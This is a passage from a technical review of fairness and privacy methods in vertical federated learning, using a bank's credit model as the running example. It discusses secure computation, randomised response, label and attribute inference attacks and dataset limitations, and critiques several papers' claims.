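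The combined model inherits some of this fairness because the covariance of a weighted sum is the weighted sum of the covariances. Hu and colleagues use this to prove a limit on the demographic parity gap:

gap ≤ √k · ‖α‖ · ρ / (s₀s₁).

‖α‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared coefficients, and s₀ and s₁ are the groups' shares. With 100 models, ‖α‖ = 0.1, ρ = 0.01 and groups of equal size, the limit is 10 × 0.1 × 0.01 / 0.25 = 0.04, or 4 percentage points.

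The proof of this guarantee treats the predictions as 0 or 1, but f is a weighted sum that can take any value. For such scores, the formula limits the gap in average scores, and approval rates can differ by more. The bank could divide every coefficient by 1,000 and lower its approval threshold to match, which would make the limit 1,000 times smaller without changing any decision. The filter alone also does not exclude unfair models. If the random models are linear and at least as many pass the filter as there are features, the bank can usually combine them into any linear model, so the protection depends on keeping the coefficients small.

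The experiments compared the filter with fair learning methods that had full access to the sensitive attribute. The table gives averages over 50 random splits of the data, with the ordinary fair method first and the filter second.

| Dataset and sensitive attribute | Ridge regression: parity gap (points) | Error | Logistic regression: parity gap (points) | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crime: whether most residents are African-American | 30.6 / 4.7 | 11.0% / 10.6% | 9.0 / 6.5 | 11.7% / 12.0% |
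| COMPAS: race | 5.2 / 0.8 | 22.8% / 23.0% | 4.1 / 3.7 | 24.3% / 26.2% |
| Credit card default: education | 9.9 / 1.2 | 23.4% / 22.8% | 7.8 / 4.9 | 24.1% / 22.4% |

The filter reduced the gap in all six comparisons but increased errors in three, so Hu and colleagues overstate the results when they write that it consistently improved both fairness and accuracy. A method that sees the sensitive attribute could do anything the filter does, so the ordinary methods probably did worse because of their settings. The credit card results are weak evidence about accuracy. About 22% of the people in that dataset defaulted, so predicting that nobody would default produces about as few errors as the best of these four models.

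### What the filter's answers reveal

Hu and colleagues conclude that the sensitive attribute is protected because it never leaves the third party. But each of the third party's answers rules out some possible versions of the sensitive column, and they do not analyse how much the answers reveal together.

A dishonest bank could use its queries to group its customers by sex. Suppose there are 100 customers, 50 of them women, and ρ is 0.01. Instead of a random model's predictions, the bank submits a list with a 2 for two chosen customers, i and j, and a 0 for everyone else. The covariance is 2(sᵢ + sⱼ − 1)/100. Its size is 0.02 if the two customers have the same sex and zero if they do not, so the bank can infer from the answer whether they match. By comparing one customer with each of the other 99, the bank can divide all 100 into two groups. This takes 99 queries, far fewer than the 5,000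 used in one of the published experiments.

Even an honest bank learns something about its customers' sex from the answers. With linear models, the answers depend only on the covariance between each feature and sex, so enough answers would determine all these covariances, except for a shared plus or minus sign. The bank could then calculate the best linear predictor of its customers' sex. The third party could limit the number of queries, check that the models are random, or add noise to its answers.

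In a vertical system, the bank cannot calculate the random models' predictions alone. With linear models, each company could draw random weights for its own features and calculate a partial score, and secure aggregation would give the third party only the totals. To fit the coefficients, the bank would also need the totals for the models that passed, so it would receive k numbers about each customer. Afterwards, each company could merge its random weights into a single set and send one partial score per applicant.

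### Adding and multiplying hidden numbers

Secure computation can hide the sensitive attribute without answering such queries. It usually starts with secret sharing, which splits a number into random-looking parts.

In a small example, all arithmetic is modulo 100, so only the last two digits count. Anna is a woman, so her s is 1. Her phone draws the random number 63 and sends it to a regulator, then sends 1 − 63 = −62, which is 38 modulo 100, to the bank. Neither the regulator nor the bank can tell from its own number whether Anna is a woman or a man, but the two numbers add up to 101, which is 1 modulo 100. Ben's s is 0, and he sends 17 to the regulator and 83 to the bank, which add up to 100, or 0 modulo 100.

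| | Bank | Regulator | Sum modulo 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 38 | 63 | 1 |
| Ben | 83 | 17 | 0 |
| Total | 21 | 80 | 1 |

Each organisation adds up its own shares. When they combine the two totals, they learn that there is one woman but not who she is.

Multiplication is harder, and the bank needs it to count the women who repaid and whose loans it approved. Suppose x and y are both 1 and both secret-shared. The two organisations have prepared shares of two random numbers and their product, say a = 7, b = 9 and c = 63. They reveal only the differences e = x − a = −6 and f = y − b = −8, which say nothing about x and y because a and b are random. The product is then

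xy = ef + fa + eb + c = 48 − 56 − 54 + 63 = 1.

Each organisation can calculate its share of the last three terms on its own, so the result stays hidden until they combine their shares. Every multiplication requires a message in each direction and a fresh set of random numbers, which the organisations can prepare in advance.

### Training and certifying a model on shares

Kilbertus, Gascón and colleagues (2018), in *Blind Justice*, use these techniques with a modeller, such as the bank, and a regulator. Customers split their sensitive attribute between the two, and neither can read it. The system performs three tasks:

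- **Certification.** The modeller and the regulator check on shares whether a model meets a fairness limit. If it does, the protocol calculates a hash, a short fingerprint from which the regulator cannot reconstruct the model, and the regulator keeps it.
- **Training.** The protocol fits a logistic regression within the fairness limit and reveals only the finished model, and only to the modeller.
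- **Verification.** A customer who doubts a decision can challenge it. The modeller enters its model into the protocol, which checks the model against the stored hash and recalculates the prediction. This catches a bank that had one model certified and used another, provided that somebody affected by the switch complains.

The fairness limit applies to the covariance between s and the score, as in the filter. Training uses multipliers that rise when the covariance is too large. In ordinary VFL, such multipliers would reveal customers' sex to the bank, but here they exist only as shares. The covariance between s and each feature does not change during training, so the protocol calculates it once. Equal opportunity would take more computation because it requires a new calculation at every step.

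The limit can also fail in the same way as the filter. Kilbertus and colleagues tried three training algorithms, and one satisfied the limit by shrinking all the weights, which left approval rates unequal. The algorithm with multipliers worked best, and its accuracy stayed within 4% of that of a method that used unencrypted data.

These are the running times on a laptop for ten passes through the data, excluding the random numbers prepared in advance:

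| Dataset | People | Features | Certification | Training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German Credit | 512 | 24 | 0.25 s | 1 min |
| COMPAS | 4,096 | 7 | 0.29 s | 7 min |
| Adult | 16,384 | 51 | 0.80 s | 43 min |
| Bank marketing | 32,768 | 62 | 0.83 s | 51 min |
| Police stops (SQF) | 65,536 | 23 | 0.77 s | 111 min |

Training took under two hours, which is far longer than on unencrypted data but acceptable for a credit model that a bank updates a few times a year. Fairness was hardest to achieve on COMPAS, where the researchers imposed a separate limit for each of seven sensitive attributes, one of which applied to only ten people in the training data. On this dataset, the model tended to predict the negative outcome for everyone.

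The privacy proof assumes that the modeller and the regulator follow the protocol and do not collude. If they did collude, they could recover each customer's sensitive attribute by adding their two shares. Kilbertus and colleagues argue that a regulator has no reason to collude, and note that more elaborate protocols would be needed if it did. The modeller also sees the other features in full, so it can still guess the attribute from proxies.

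The method assumes that the modeller has all the features, but adapting it to several companies looks feasible. The shop and the phone company would also have to split their features into shares, with the customers in the same order. Kilbertus and colleagues estimate that hiding the features and labels too would only double the computation, although they did not test this. The phone company could submit the sex column on its customers' behalf. It could also take the regulator's place in the calculation, since it already knows everyone's sex, but then nobody independent would certify the model.

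### Private audits

Measuring the gap is easier than training a fair model. *PrivFair* (Pentyala, Melanson and colleagues, 2022) presents a software library for auditing a finished model. A company splits its model into shares, and an investigator does the same with a set of test records that includes the labels and the sensitive attribute. From these shares, two or three servers calculate demographic parity, equal opportunity, equalized odds or accuracy by group, and only the investigator learns the result.

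The time depends greatly on what the protocol assumes about the servers. "Passive" protocols assume that a server follows the rules but may collect what information it can, while "active" protocols also protect against a server that breaks the rules. The three-server versions assume that at most one server is corrupt.

| Audit | Two servers, passive / active | Three servers, passive / active |
|---|---|---|
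| Demographic parity of a credit model (logistic regression, 200 people) | 3.3 s / 239 s | 1.4 s / 6.4 s |
| Equalized odds of an emotion recogniser (neural network, 56 images) | 98 min / 11.9 hours | 30 s / 199 s |

If the time grows in proportion to the number of people, auditing the credit model on 100,000 customers would take about 11 minutes in the fastest setting and 33 hours in the slowest.

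Nearly all of the neural network's running time went into making the predictions. In the slowest setting, the fairness calculation took 229 of the 42,745 seconds. This helps in VFL, where the bank already has the predictions and labels. Pentyala and colleagues assume that one investigator holds all the test data, but the three companies could score the customers in the usual way and use secure computation only to join the predictions and labels with the sex column. The bank would learn the gap without learning anyone's sex.

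### Repairing the features before training

Another option is to correct the features themselves so that each has a similar distribution in both groups. *Fairness-Driven Private Collaborative Machine Learning* (Pessach, Tassa and Shmueli, 2021) does this by sorting each group's values into bins with equal numbers of people, then moving the advantaged group's values into the other group's corresponding bins. Suppose men's spending in one bin runs from 100 to 200 euros and women's in the matching bin from 60 to 120. A man who spent 150 is halfway through his bin, so a full repair changes his value to 90, the midpoint of the women's bin.

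The parties find the edges of the bins through a secure binary search. They guess a value, use secure addition to count how many people fall below it, and adjust the guess. On COMPAS, the sum of the gaps in false positive and false negative rates fell from 0.29 to 0.08, while accuracy fell by less than 1%. Three bins worked about as well as ten.

The method covers only horizontal data, and Pessach and colleagues leave other arrangements to future work. In a vertical system, the shop and the phone company could find the edges for the shop's features together, although the protocol would have to join their columns. But the shop would learn who the men are when it made the repair, because it has to change only the men's values. The companies could avoid this by repairing the values on shares and passing the repaired shares straight to secure training.

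The method treats each feature separately, so it can also miss proxies that are split between companies. In the earlier XOR example, it would find nothing to repair, even though the two companies' features together revealed everyone's sex.

### What private VFL training costs now

Neural networks with several feature holders are much more demanding than logistic regression. *Secure and Privacy-Preserving Vertical Federated Learning* (Jin, Rachuri and colleagues, 2026) reduces the amount of secure computation by leaving each company's local model out of it. The companies send shares of their local representations to three servers, which train the top part of the model on the shares and add noise for differential privacy. The protocol assumes that at most one server is corrupt and that even a corrupt server follows the rules.

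In the tests, two companies each held part of every image, and the top part of the model was a single layer. With local representations of 1,000 numbers and the local models kept fixed, a batch of 128 images took 14.6 seconds and 454 megabytes of traffic over a fast local network. Updating the local models as well took 133 seconds and 6.2 gigabytes per batch.

At those rates, 20 passes through the records of 100,000 customers would take about two and a half days if the local models were fixed and 24 days if they were updated. A credit model could take much less time because it needs shorter representations. Reducing them from 1,000 numbers to 512 roughly halved the time. If the time kept falling in proportion, 20 passes with fixed local models and representations of 32 numbers would take about two hours.

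The noise also made the models less accurate. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories, accuracy fell from 90.0% without protection to between 52% and 70% at ε = 1, depending on the version. In a longer training run at ε = 1, the secure protocols reached between 49% and 66%, while adding noise to each company's representations instead gave about 10%, no better than guessing.

Jin and colleagues do not address fairness between groups, and their experiments use photographs and handwritten letters, with no sensitive attribute. But a column of shared values for s would fit naturally into the protocol. The servers could calculate the group losses and fairness multipliers on shares, and the bank would see neither. However, the protocol caps each person's gradient before adding noise, so if a fairness multiplier raised a woman's gradient above the cap, the protocol would cut it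 back and undo part of the correction.

### Reporting the attribute with deliberate errors

Secure computation hides the inputs but does not limit what the finished model reveals about them. Mozannar, Ohannessian and Srebro (2020), in *Fair Learning with Private Demographic Data*, raise this objection to Kilbertus and colleagues and propose a simpler alternative. Randomised response sometimes replaces a person's sensitive attribute with a wrong value, and the bank receives only the noisy version, z. Unlike the noisy summary in SCC-VFL, this gives the bank a separate entry for every customer.

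With two groups, an entry is correct with probability e^ε/(1 + e^ε). If that probability is 0.75, ε is ln 3, or about 1.1, and a report of "woman" is three times as likely from a woman as from a man. The bank can still combine the report with other data. If purchases and phone use suggest a 78.4% chance that a customer is a woman, as in the earlier majority-vote example, a report of "woman" raises that chance to about 92%.

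Suppose half the customers are women, and the bank approves 50% of women and 70% of men. Among customers with z = woman, 75% really are women, so the approval rate is 0.75 × 50% + 0.25 × 70% = 55%. Among those with z = man, the rate is 65%. The observed gap is therefore 10 points, while the true gap is 20. The bank knows the error rate, so it can divide the observed gap by 0.75 − 0.25 = 0.5 to recover the true one.

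The divisor changes if the groups differ in size. If only 20% of the customers are women, 35% of the reports will still be "woman", and only 43% of those will be correct. The approval rates become 61.4% and 68.5%, a gap of 7 points. Dividing by 0.5 would give 14, which is too low. The right divisor is the share of women among the "woman" reports minus their share among the "man" reports, 0.429 − 0.077 = 0.352. The bank can calculate this without knowing anyone's sex, because the 35% is enough to work out that 20% of its customers are women. For equal opportunity, it would do the same calculation among customers who repaid.

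### How many more customers the bank needs

Dividing by 0.5 also doubles the random error. With 10,000 customers, half of them women, and the approval rates above, the standard error of the gap is about 1 point with the true column and 2 points with the noisy one. Halving an error requires four times as many people, so the bank would need about 40,000 customers to measure the gap as precisely as with the true column. The number of customers needed rises quickly as privacy gets stronger. At ε = 0.1, entries are correct only 52.5% of the time, the divisor is 0.05, and the bank needs about 400 times as many customers as with the true column.

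Mozannar and colleagues also prove a worst-case limit on the error for equalized odds, but it is very cautious. At ε = 1.1, with all four combinations of sex and repayment equally common, it would require about 24 million people to measure the gap to within 5 percentage points with 95% confidence. The ordinary standard error is a better guide for planning. The limit still shows why small groups are a problem, because the number of people it requires grows with the inverse fourth power of the smallest combination's share.

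### Training on noisy reports

If a model does not use z to make its predictions, a gap of exactly zero between the reported groups means the gap between the real groups is also zero. This is little help in practice, because training only brings gaps close to zero. In the example with equal groups, limiting the gap between the reported groups to 5 points would allow a gap of 10 points between the real ones.

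Mozannar and colleagues therefore use half the data to train a model that is approximately fair to the reported groups, then use the other half to adjust its decisions, correcting for the noise. On the Adult dataset, the two steps together produced smaller gaps between groups than the first step alone at every privacy level tested, but were less accurate. Because the second step uses each new applicant's reported group, a US lender could hardly adopt it, even though the noise makes some reports wrong.

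Noisy reports are the easiest of these approaches to use with several feature holders. The phone company could send the bank a noisy sex column once, and the bank could run Liu and colleagues' constrained method with z in place of s and a tighter limit to allow for the noise. Reusing that column in every training round would cause no further privacy loss. But the phone company must not generate new noise each time the bank asks, because with five independent reports about the same customer, each correct 75% of the time, the majority would be right about 90% of the time.

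The mathematics also applies when only some customers disclose their sex. The measured equalized-odds gap stays correct, apart from random error, if whether a customer answers depends only on their sex and whether they repaid. The earlier survey example does not meet this condition because, among customers of the same sex who repaid, those the bank would have approved were more likely to answer.

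If nobody has recorded the attribute, the bank can only estimate it. US researchers often estimate race from a person's surname and address. Mozannar and colleagues warn that such proxies can give a biased measure of discrimination. They show that for equalized odds, the bias disappears in large samples if the estimated probabilities are accurate given both the features and the label. But to learn those probabilities, the bank would need a sample of customers whose race it already knew.

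## Do the messages exchanged for fairness reveal private data?

Many of the messages exchanged for fairness can reveal private data. Keeping raw data local stops one company from copying another's table, but a message calculated from a private record may contain the same facts in another form. Suppose the shop's local model divides a customer's yearly spending by 100. The shop sends the bank 40 for someone who spent 4,000 euros, and if the bank works out the rule, it can calculate every customer's spending. Real local models are more complicated and lose some information, but ordinary training doesn't ensure that they remove the private information.

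Researchers have studied three leaks. A passive party may infer the labels, the active party may infer another company's features, and anyone who sees the representations may infer a sensitive attribute. All three occur in ordinary training, and fairness methods add more messages about each customer.

### Labels

In *Label Inference Attacks Against Vertical Federated Learning*, Fu, Zhang and colleagues (2022) were among the first to test what a passive party could learn about the labels. The gradient-sign attack described earlier recovered every training label in all six of their datasets when the server just added up the companies' outputs.

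Their second attack also works when the server has trainable layers of its own. After training, the shop adds a small classifier to its local model and trains the combination on a few customers whose labels it knows. It could get these by asking its own employees whether they repaid their loans. These are some of the results, with half of the features in the attacker's hands:

| Dataset | Classes | Labels the attacker knew | Attack accuracy, training data | Attack accuracy, new data | Joint model's accuracy |
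|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (photographs) | 10 | 40 | 80.2% | 63.0% | 82.8% |
| Yahoo Answers (text) | 10 | 100 | 63.4% | 63.7% | 71.7% |
| Criteo (clicks on adverts) | 2 | 100 | 68.3% | 67.9% | 71.3% |

On CIFAR-10, the same procedure with an untrained local model was right only 17.0% of the time, so most of the attack's accuracy came from the joint training. In a third attack, the shop exaggerates its updates so that the joint model relies more on the shop's features. This raised the attack's accuracy on the CIFAR-10 training data to 84.8% and lowered the joint model's accuracy by only 1.4 percentage points, a drop the bank might not notice.

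Fu and colleagues think the attacks work because the bank's gradients teach the shop's model to represent the labels. Liu, Xu and colleagues dispute this in *Revisiting Label Inference Attacks in Vertical Federated Learning* (2026). They argue that the server's layers learn the labels, that the local models mostly extract features, and that the attacks succeed when the features happen to fall into the same groups as the labels. Pictures of handwritten digits, for example, form ten natural groups, one for each digit. To break this match, they kept the pictures and changed the task, in one case to telling odd digits from even ones. They report that the accuracy of Fu and colleagues' second attack then fell from 93.9% to 18.7%.

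Nearly all of that fall comes from the scale they use. They divide the attack's accuracy by the accuracy of random guessing, then multiply by 10%, the guessing rate for ten digits. A perfect attack on the odd-or-even task would therefore score only 20%, and a score of 18.7% means the attacker was right about 93% of the time, almost as often as before. Some attacks did fail. On photographs of house numbers, an attack that groups similar representations scored 9.6% on the hardest new task, slightly below the 10% that guessing scores on this scale.

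The proof makes a related mistake by treating the labels as the last step of the network's calculation, which would mean that each layer contains at least as much information about them as the one before. This is true of the model's predictions, but the real labels exist before the calculation starts. Training can make the information already in the shop's purchase records easier to extract, but processing those records cannot add information about who repaid.

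Liu, Xu and colleagues also propose a defence: giving the server more of the layers and the companies fewer. Moving three layers to the server reduced the grouping attack's success rate on one set of photographs from 44.3% to 13.8%, close to guessing. The success rate of Fu and colleagues' attack on the house numbers fell less, from 83.9% to 64.5%. The defence does not stop the gradient-sign attack. Shorter local models also pass on more of the raw features, so protecting the bank's labels this way exposes more of the shop's data.

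*LEA* (Jiang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer attack that needs no known labels. The attacker sorts its customers into two groups by their features. It calculates the first gradient it would receive if one group had repaid and if the other had, then keeps the assumption that better matches the actual gradient. On breast cancer data, in one simple setting, the similarity between the calculated and actual gradients was 0.996 for the right assumption and −0.438 for the wrong one, where 1 means the same direction. The attack identified malignant and benign tumours with 91.5% to 96.5% accuracy, compared with about 63% for always guessing "benign".

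The attack's accuracy of 81% to 94% on the credit data is much less impressive, because one label is about ten times as common as the other, and always guessing the common one would be right about 91% of the time. The attack also depends on features that separate the two groups. With a single credit feature, it was right 50.8% of the time.

Adding noise to the gradients did not stop the attack, even when the noise was strong enough to damage the joint model. Jiang and colleagues suggest that the bank secretly swap the codes for "repaid" and "defaulted". The swap fails when one outcome is much rarer, as default usually is, because the sizes of the two groups reveal which is which. Other common protections are also incomplete. *Batch Label Inference and Replacement Attacks* (2021) presents an attack that recovers labels from gradients averaged over a whole batch, even though the parties encrypt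 their messages. *A Survey of Privacy Threats and Defense in Vertical Federated Learning* (2024) describes one that recovers labels from representations despite label differential privacy, which adds noise to the labels.

### Features

The bank may be able to work out the shop's data from the predictions. If the model adds a partial score from the bank to one from the shop, the bank can subtract its own score from the total to get the shop's score. If the shop has only one feature and the bank knows its weight, dividing the shop's score by that weight gives the customer's exact value. Liu and colleagues' survey lists this as an equality-solving attack. If the shop has 20 features, many combinations of values fit the same score, and the bank has to look for the most plausible one.

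Madabushi, Ali and colleagues (2025) test two such attacks in *PRIVEE*. They assume the active party knows the entire joint model, including the other companies' weights, and sees the predicted probability of every class. The first assumption favours the attacker, since the shop normally keeps its weights private. In one attack, the active party guesses the missing features, runs the model on them, and adjusts the guess until the output matches the real one.

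On pictures of digits, the mean squared error of the guessed pixels was mostly between 0.09 and 0.11. If brightness runs from 0 to 1, the attack recovered hardly anything, because guessing the average brightness for every pixel would give an error of about 0.095. Feature inference may work better on data with fewer and more closely related columns, but these figures are weak evidence of that.

Adding noise to the released probabilities as a defence reduced accuracy on Adult by 10.8% at ε = 0.5. PRIVEE instead distorts the sizes of the probabilities but keeps their order, so the predicted class never changes. It needs a trusted coordinator to calculate the real probabilities and hide them from the active party. In the running example, the bank is the server and calculates them itself, so PRIVEE would not protect the shop.

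### Sensitive attributes

*A Taxonomy of Attacks and Defenses in Split Learning* (2025) describes how an attacker can use a classifier to infer a sensitive attribute from people's representations, much as Qi and colleagues' attackers did. The attacker trains the classifier on people whose attribute it already knows, so it must be able to match those people to their representations. A bank can do this because it already matches every representation to a customer.

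*Informationally Compressive Anonymization* (2026) adds that an attack should be judged only by how much it improves on guessing from population frequencies. In the Adult dataset, 67.5% of the people are men, so an attacker who used the representations to infer sex with 70% accuracy would have gained only 2.5 percentage points over always guessing "male".

Peng, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Equilibrium-Driven Vertical Federated Learning with Selective Privacy Protection*, try to make this attack fail. Each company trains a "surrogate head" to guess a sensitive attribute from the company's own representation, and trains its local model to defeat the guess while keeping the joint prediction accurate. Company k maximises

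q_k · u − α · c_k.

In this formula, u is the usefulness of the joint model, c_k is the company's loss of privacy, which rises as the surrogate's guesses improve, and α sets the importance of privacy. The server uses the Shapley value to set the weights q_k, which add up to 1. A company's Shapley value is the average amount it adds to the model's usefulness over every order in which the companies could join. Suppose the shop alone achieves 50% of the joint model's usefulness and the phone company alone achieves 30%. The shop adds 50% if it joins first and 70% if it joins second, so its weight is the average, 0.6, and the phone company's is 0.4. The company with the more useful data therefore puts more weight on accuracy relative to privacy.

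Peng and colleagues tested the method on three tasks: recognising actors' emotions while hiding their gender, predicting deaths in intensive care while hiding whether patients had long stays, and recognising smiles or grey hair while hiding sex and youth. They compared it with ordinary VFL, two methods that add noise, one that compresses the representations, and a version of their own method with equal weights. In their graphs, their method has the best combinations of accuracy and privacy. In the emotion test, the F1 scores for guessing gender range from roughly 0.4 to 0.6 across all the methods, so there was only a modest leak to remove. The method took 44% more computation than ordinary VFL, or 19% more with equal weights.

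The privacy scores are based on the surrogate's guesses, but Elazar and Goldberg's experiments showed that a new attacker may succeed where the one used in training fails. Each surrogate also sees only one company's representation. In the earlier XOR example, neither the shop's surrogate nor the bank's could infer anything about a customer's sex, but anyone with both representations could determine it for every customer.

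The method also assumes that each company knows the attribute it wants to hide. Only the phone company has recorded sex, so the shop could not train a surrogate for it. In every round, the server sends all the companies all the representations and the server's part of the model. Each company's objective also includes the prediction loss, which depends on the label, so the shop would apparently need the bank's repayment records too. The method makes sex harder to infer, but it gives the companies much more access to each other's features and labels.

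### Why hiding sex requires messages about sex

A representation without information about sex protects customers from attribute inference and prevents the model from treating women and men differently. But training one requires information about how each customer's representation should change, which depends on the customer's sex. The gradients the phone company returns in FairVFL can therefore reveal sex to the server, and the messages νᵢ in the constrained method can reveal it to the shop.

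SCC-VFL has a similar problem, although Wasif and colleagues intend to keep the sensitive attribute from the server. The bank scores both the real and the edited version of each customer. In the earlier example, the edit raised the young applicant's score. It would usually lower an older applicant's, so the direction of the change suggests the customer's age group. An attacker who studied only the real representations would miss this clue.

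Secure computation can hide such signals but takes much longer. Adding noise is faster, but it weakens the correction as well as the leak. Suppose the phone company's message is 1 for each woman and −1 for each man, plus Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 5. The bank would guess a customer's sex correctly 58% of the time from one message. If the phone company sent the message in 100 rounds with new noise each time, the bank could average the messages and guess correctly 98% of the time.

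The correction is less sensitive to noise because it sums over many customers, whose noise partly cancels. With 10,000 women, the signal totals 10,000 and the noise in that total has a standard deviation of 5,000. With only 100 women, the signal totals 100 and the noise has a standard deviation of 500. Averaging over rounds reduces the noise in both cases, but the correction for the smaller group remains ten times as noisy relative to its signal.

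Differentially private training usually limits the size of each person's gradient, which can also reduce accuracy for smaller groups. Suppose a batch has 90 men with gradients of size 0.5 and 10 women with gradients of size 4, because the model predicts badly for women. Without a limit, women contribute 40 of the total gradient size of 85, or 47%. With a limit of 1, they contribute 10 of 55, or 18%, so training does much less to correct the model's errors on women.

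Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Linkage on Security, Privacy and Fairness in Federated Learning*, report earlier findings that differential privacy can worsen unfairness as well as reduce accuracy. Their survey covers federated learning in general, so it does not show how large the effect would be in a vertical credit model. The 10.8% loss on Adult does not show this either, because it is an average and could hide a larger loss for women. A bank that adds noise should therefore measure accuracy separately for each group.

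### Guarantees, failed attacks and ambiguous messages

A formal guarantee such as differential privacy limits what any attacker can learn from a released result, even with methods not yet invented. If the guarantee covers a customer's sex with ε = 1 and a negligible δ, the result can multiply an attacker's odds by at most 2.7, which would raise a 50% guess to 73%. But the guarantee applies only to the results included in the proof, such as SCC-VFL's summary of age. Wasif and colleagues also leave to future work how the privacy loss adds up when the parties select features repeatedly. By the simplest accounting, five selections would raise the earlier total ε of about 19 to about 97, which is too high to give meaningful protection.

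Failed attacks are weaker evidence, because a different attacker may succeed. In Jiang and colleagues' comparison, when the attacker knew no labels, Fu and colleagues' second attack did no better than guessing, but the new attack recovered most of the labels from the same data. The evidence that FairVFL hides sex also comes from failed attacks. It is still better than the evidence for Peng and colleagues' method, because Qi and colleagues tested FairVFL by training new attackers on the finished representations.

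Some papers argue instead that many different private records could have produced the same message. Even a valid proof of this can offer little privacy, because it rules out only exact recovery. The theorem about νᵢ, discussed earlier, is an example.

Madabushi and colleagues prove that infinitely many sets of probabilities fit each result PRIVEE releases. Suppose the coordinator multiplies the larger of two probabilities by a random number between 1.5 and 2, and the bank sees 1.4. The true probability is then between 0.70 and 0.93, so the bank has learned a good deal about the customer even though infinitely many values remain possible. If it can repeat the query with new random numbers, the smallest result will approach 1.2, and dividing by 1.5 gives the true probability, 0.80. Madabushi and colleagues acknowledge that their guarantee is not differential privacy and does not hold against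 unlimited repeated queries.

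## Would the reported results hold for real organisations?

A bank cannot tell from the published experiments which fairness method would work best for it, or whether any would work as well as reported. Researchers tested the three methods designed for vertical systems separately and with different measures. They also mostly used public tables, which they split among simulated companies.

### Three methods, three measures

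| | Constrained method (Liu and colleagues) | FairVFL (Qi and colleagues) | SCC-VFL (Wasif and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who holds s | The active party and the server | Separate platforms | One trusted party or a secure enclave |
| What each participant must be trusted with | Server and active party: everyone's label and s. Passive parties: messages that depend on both | Server: all local representations, and gradients that depend on s. Platforms with s: protected representations. Label owner: a noisy unified representation | Trusted party: everyone's s. Server: labels, and representations of real and edited features. Policy group: the choice of permitted features |
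| Fairness notion | Similar average loss for both groups among people with the favourable label | Counterfactual fairness, through a representation without s | Stable predictions when permitted features change |
| Measure reported | Gaps in false positive and false negative rates | F1 score of attackers who guess s | Flip rate (plus group gaps on ACS only) |
| Datasets | Adult, Compas, Crime | Adult, news reading, CelebA | German Credit, Heart Disease, COMPAS, ACS |
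| Parties with features | Six, one of them active | Three (two for CelebA) | Three |

None of the three papers compares these methods directly. Liu and colleagues tested theirs against uncorrected training and two threshold corrections. Qi and colleagues discuss the constrained method and object that the server has to know which group each person belongs to, but they did not include it in their tests. Wasif and colleagues cite neither of the other two papers.

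Readers also cannot rank the results by converting one measure into another, because a model can do well on one and badly on another. Suppose again that 60 of 100 women and 80 of 100 men repay, and that the bank approves the best 70 borrowers in each group. If the unified representation contains only this decision, attackers learn nothing about sex from it, because the approval rates are equal. But the bank approves 10 of the 40 women who default and none of the 20 men who do, so the false positive rates differ by 25 percentage points. It also refuses 10 of the 80 men who repay and none of the 60 women who do, so the false negative rates differ by 12.5 points.

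A model that judged every borrower correctly would have no error gaps, but if its representation contained sex, attackers would infer it correctly every time. Whether or not the representation contained sex, the model's flip rate would depend on which features the tester chose to edit.

Papers that use the same dataset may still set different tasks. Liu and colleagues used 45,222 people from Adult and kept gender as an input, while Qi and colleagues used 30,000 and left out gender and age. Before any correction, accuracy was about 85% in one paper and 81% in the other. The two COMPAS experiments differ even more. Liu and colleagues predicted any reoffending, and their uncorrected models were right about 70% of the time. Wasif and colleagues predicted violent reoffending, and all five of their methods were right about 97% of the time.

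### Old labels and small test sets

Adult comes from a US census survey of 1994. In *Retiring Adult*, Ding, Hardt and colleagues (2021) criticise its income cut-off of $50,000 in particular. About a quarter of the people in the data earned more than that, but only about 11% of the women and 12% of the Black people did. They show that changing the cut-off changes both the size of the measured gaps and how much a correction helps. A result for one arbitrary cut-off that only a quarter of people exceed is a weak guide to lending, where the favourable outcome is usually the more common one. Ding and colleagues published newer census data as a replacement, and the ACS tests of SCC-VFL use it.

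The news organisation ProPublica assembled the COMPAS data from court records in Broward County, Florida, for a 2016 investigation of a risk score. The label depends on whether the authorities charged someone with a new offence, so it partly reflects where the police look. Barenstein (2019), in *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited*, also found that ProPublica had mistakenly applied a two-year cut-off only to people who did not reoffend. Applying it to everyone lowers the two-year reoffending rate from 45.1% to 36.2%.

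The test sets are also small. Liu and colleagues tested on 478 people from Compas, which leaves about 120 for each combination of race and outcome. If a model misjudges 30% of the people in two such groups, the gap between their error rates has a standard error of about 6 percentage points. On this dataset, the false negative gap was 2 percentage points for the constrained linear model and 5 for the threshold correction, so chance could easily explain the difference. SCC-VFL's test set for Heart Disease has about 90 patients, so a single flipped prediction changes the rate for that run by 1.1 percentage points.

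### Dividing one table into artificial companies

Liu and colleagues gave 19 of Adult's 104 columns to the active party and 17 to each of the five passive parties. Adult has 104 columns because each category, such as "married", gets its own. If they split the data after creating these columns, one company could hold the "married" column and another the "divorced" column for the same customers, which would not happen with real companies.

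Qi and colleagues divided Adult's twelve remaining fields among three platforms at random. In practice, related features tend to stay together, because a shop records all its customers' purchases and a phone company all their calls. Random division often separates them. If each platform gets four fields, two fields such as marital status and family relationship have an 8 in 11 chance of landing on different platforms. Several platforms then hold similar proxies for sex, and each can find much of the problem in its own data. A real division could put the strong proxies in one company, or scatter weak ones that reveal sex only in combination. Qi and colleagues state that FairVFL does not depend on how the features are divided, but report no test of different divisions.

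Their other two datasets are divided more naturally, but both have limits. The three kinds of news record all came from Microsoft's services. In CelebA, the platform without the photographs has only two attributes for each person, straight hair and wavy hair, and the photographs usually show both.

Some of the results hardly depend on how the columns are divided among companies. A linear model adds up one term per column, so the best model within a given fairness limit is the same whichever company holds each column. The constrained method's linear results therefore show that separate companies can find this model, but they show little about realistic divisions. The SCC-VFL tests use a single joined network, so they do not test a realistic division either.

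*VertiBench* (Wu, Hou and He, 2023) provides software that divides features among companies, with a setting, α, that controls how unevenly the useful features are spread. The software draws a probability for each company from a Dirichlet distribution, a standard way to generate random shares that add up to 1, and then assigns each feature according to these probabilities. With four companies and α = 100, each company's probability is 25%, give or take about 2 percentage points. With α = 0.1, the typical deviation is 37 points, so one company usually gets most of the features.

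Another setting, β, controls how closely the features of different companies are correlated. The software searches for the divisions with the lowest and highest correlation, and then for one that comes close to

target = (1 − β) × lowest + β × highest.

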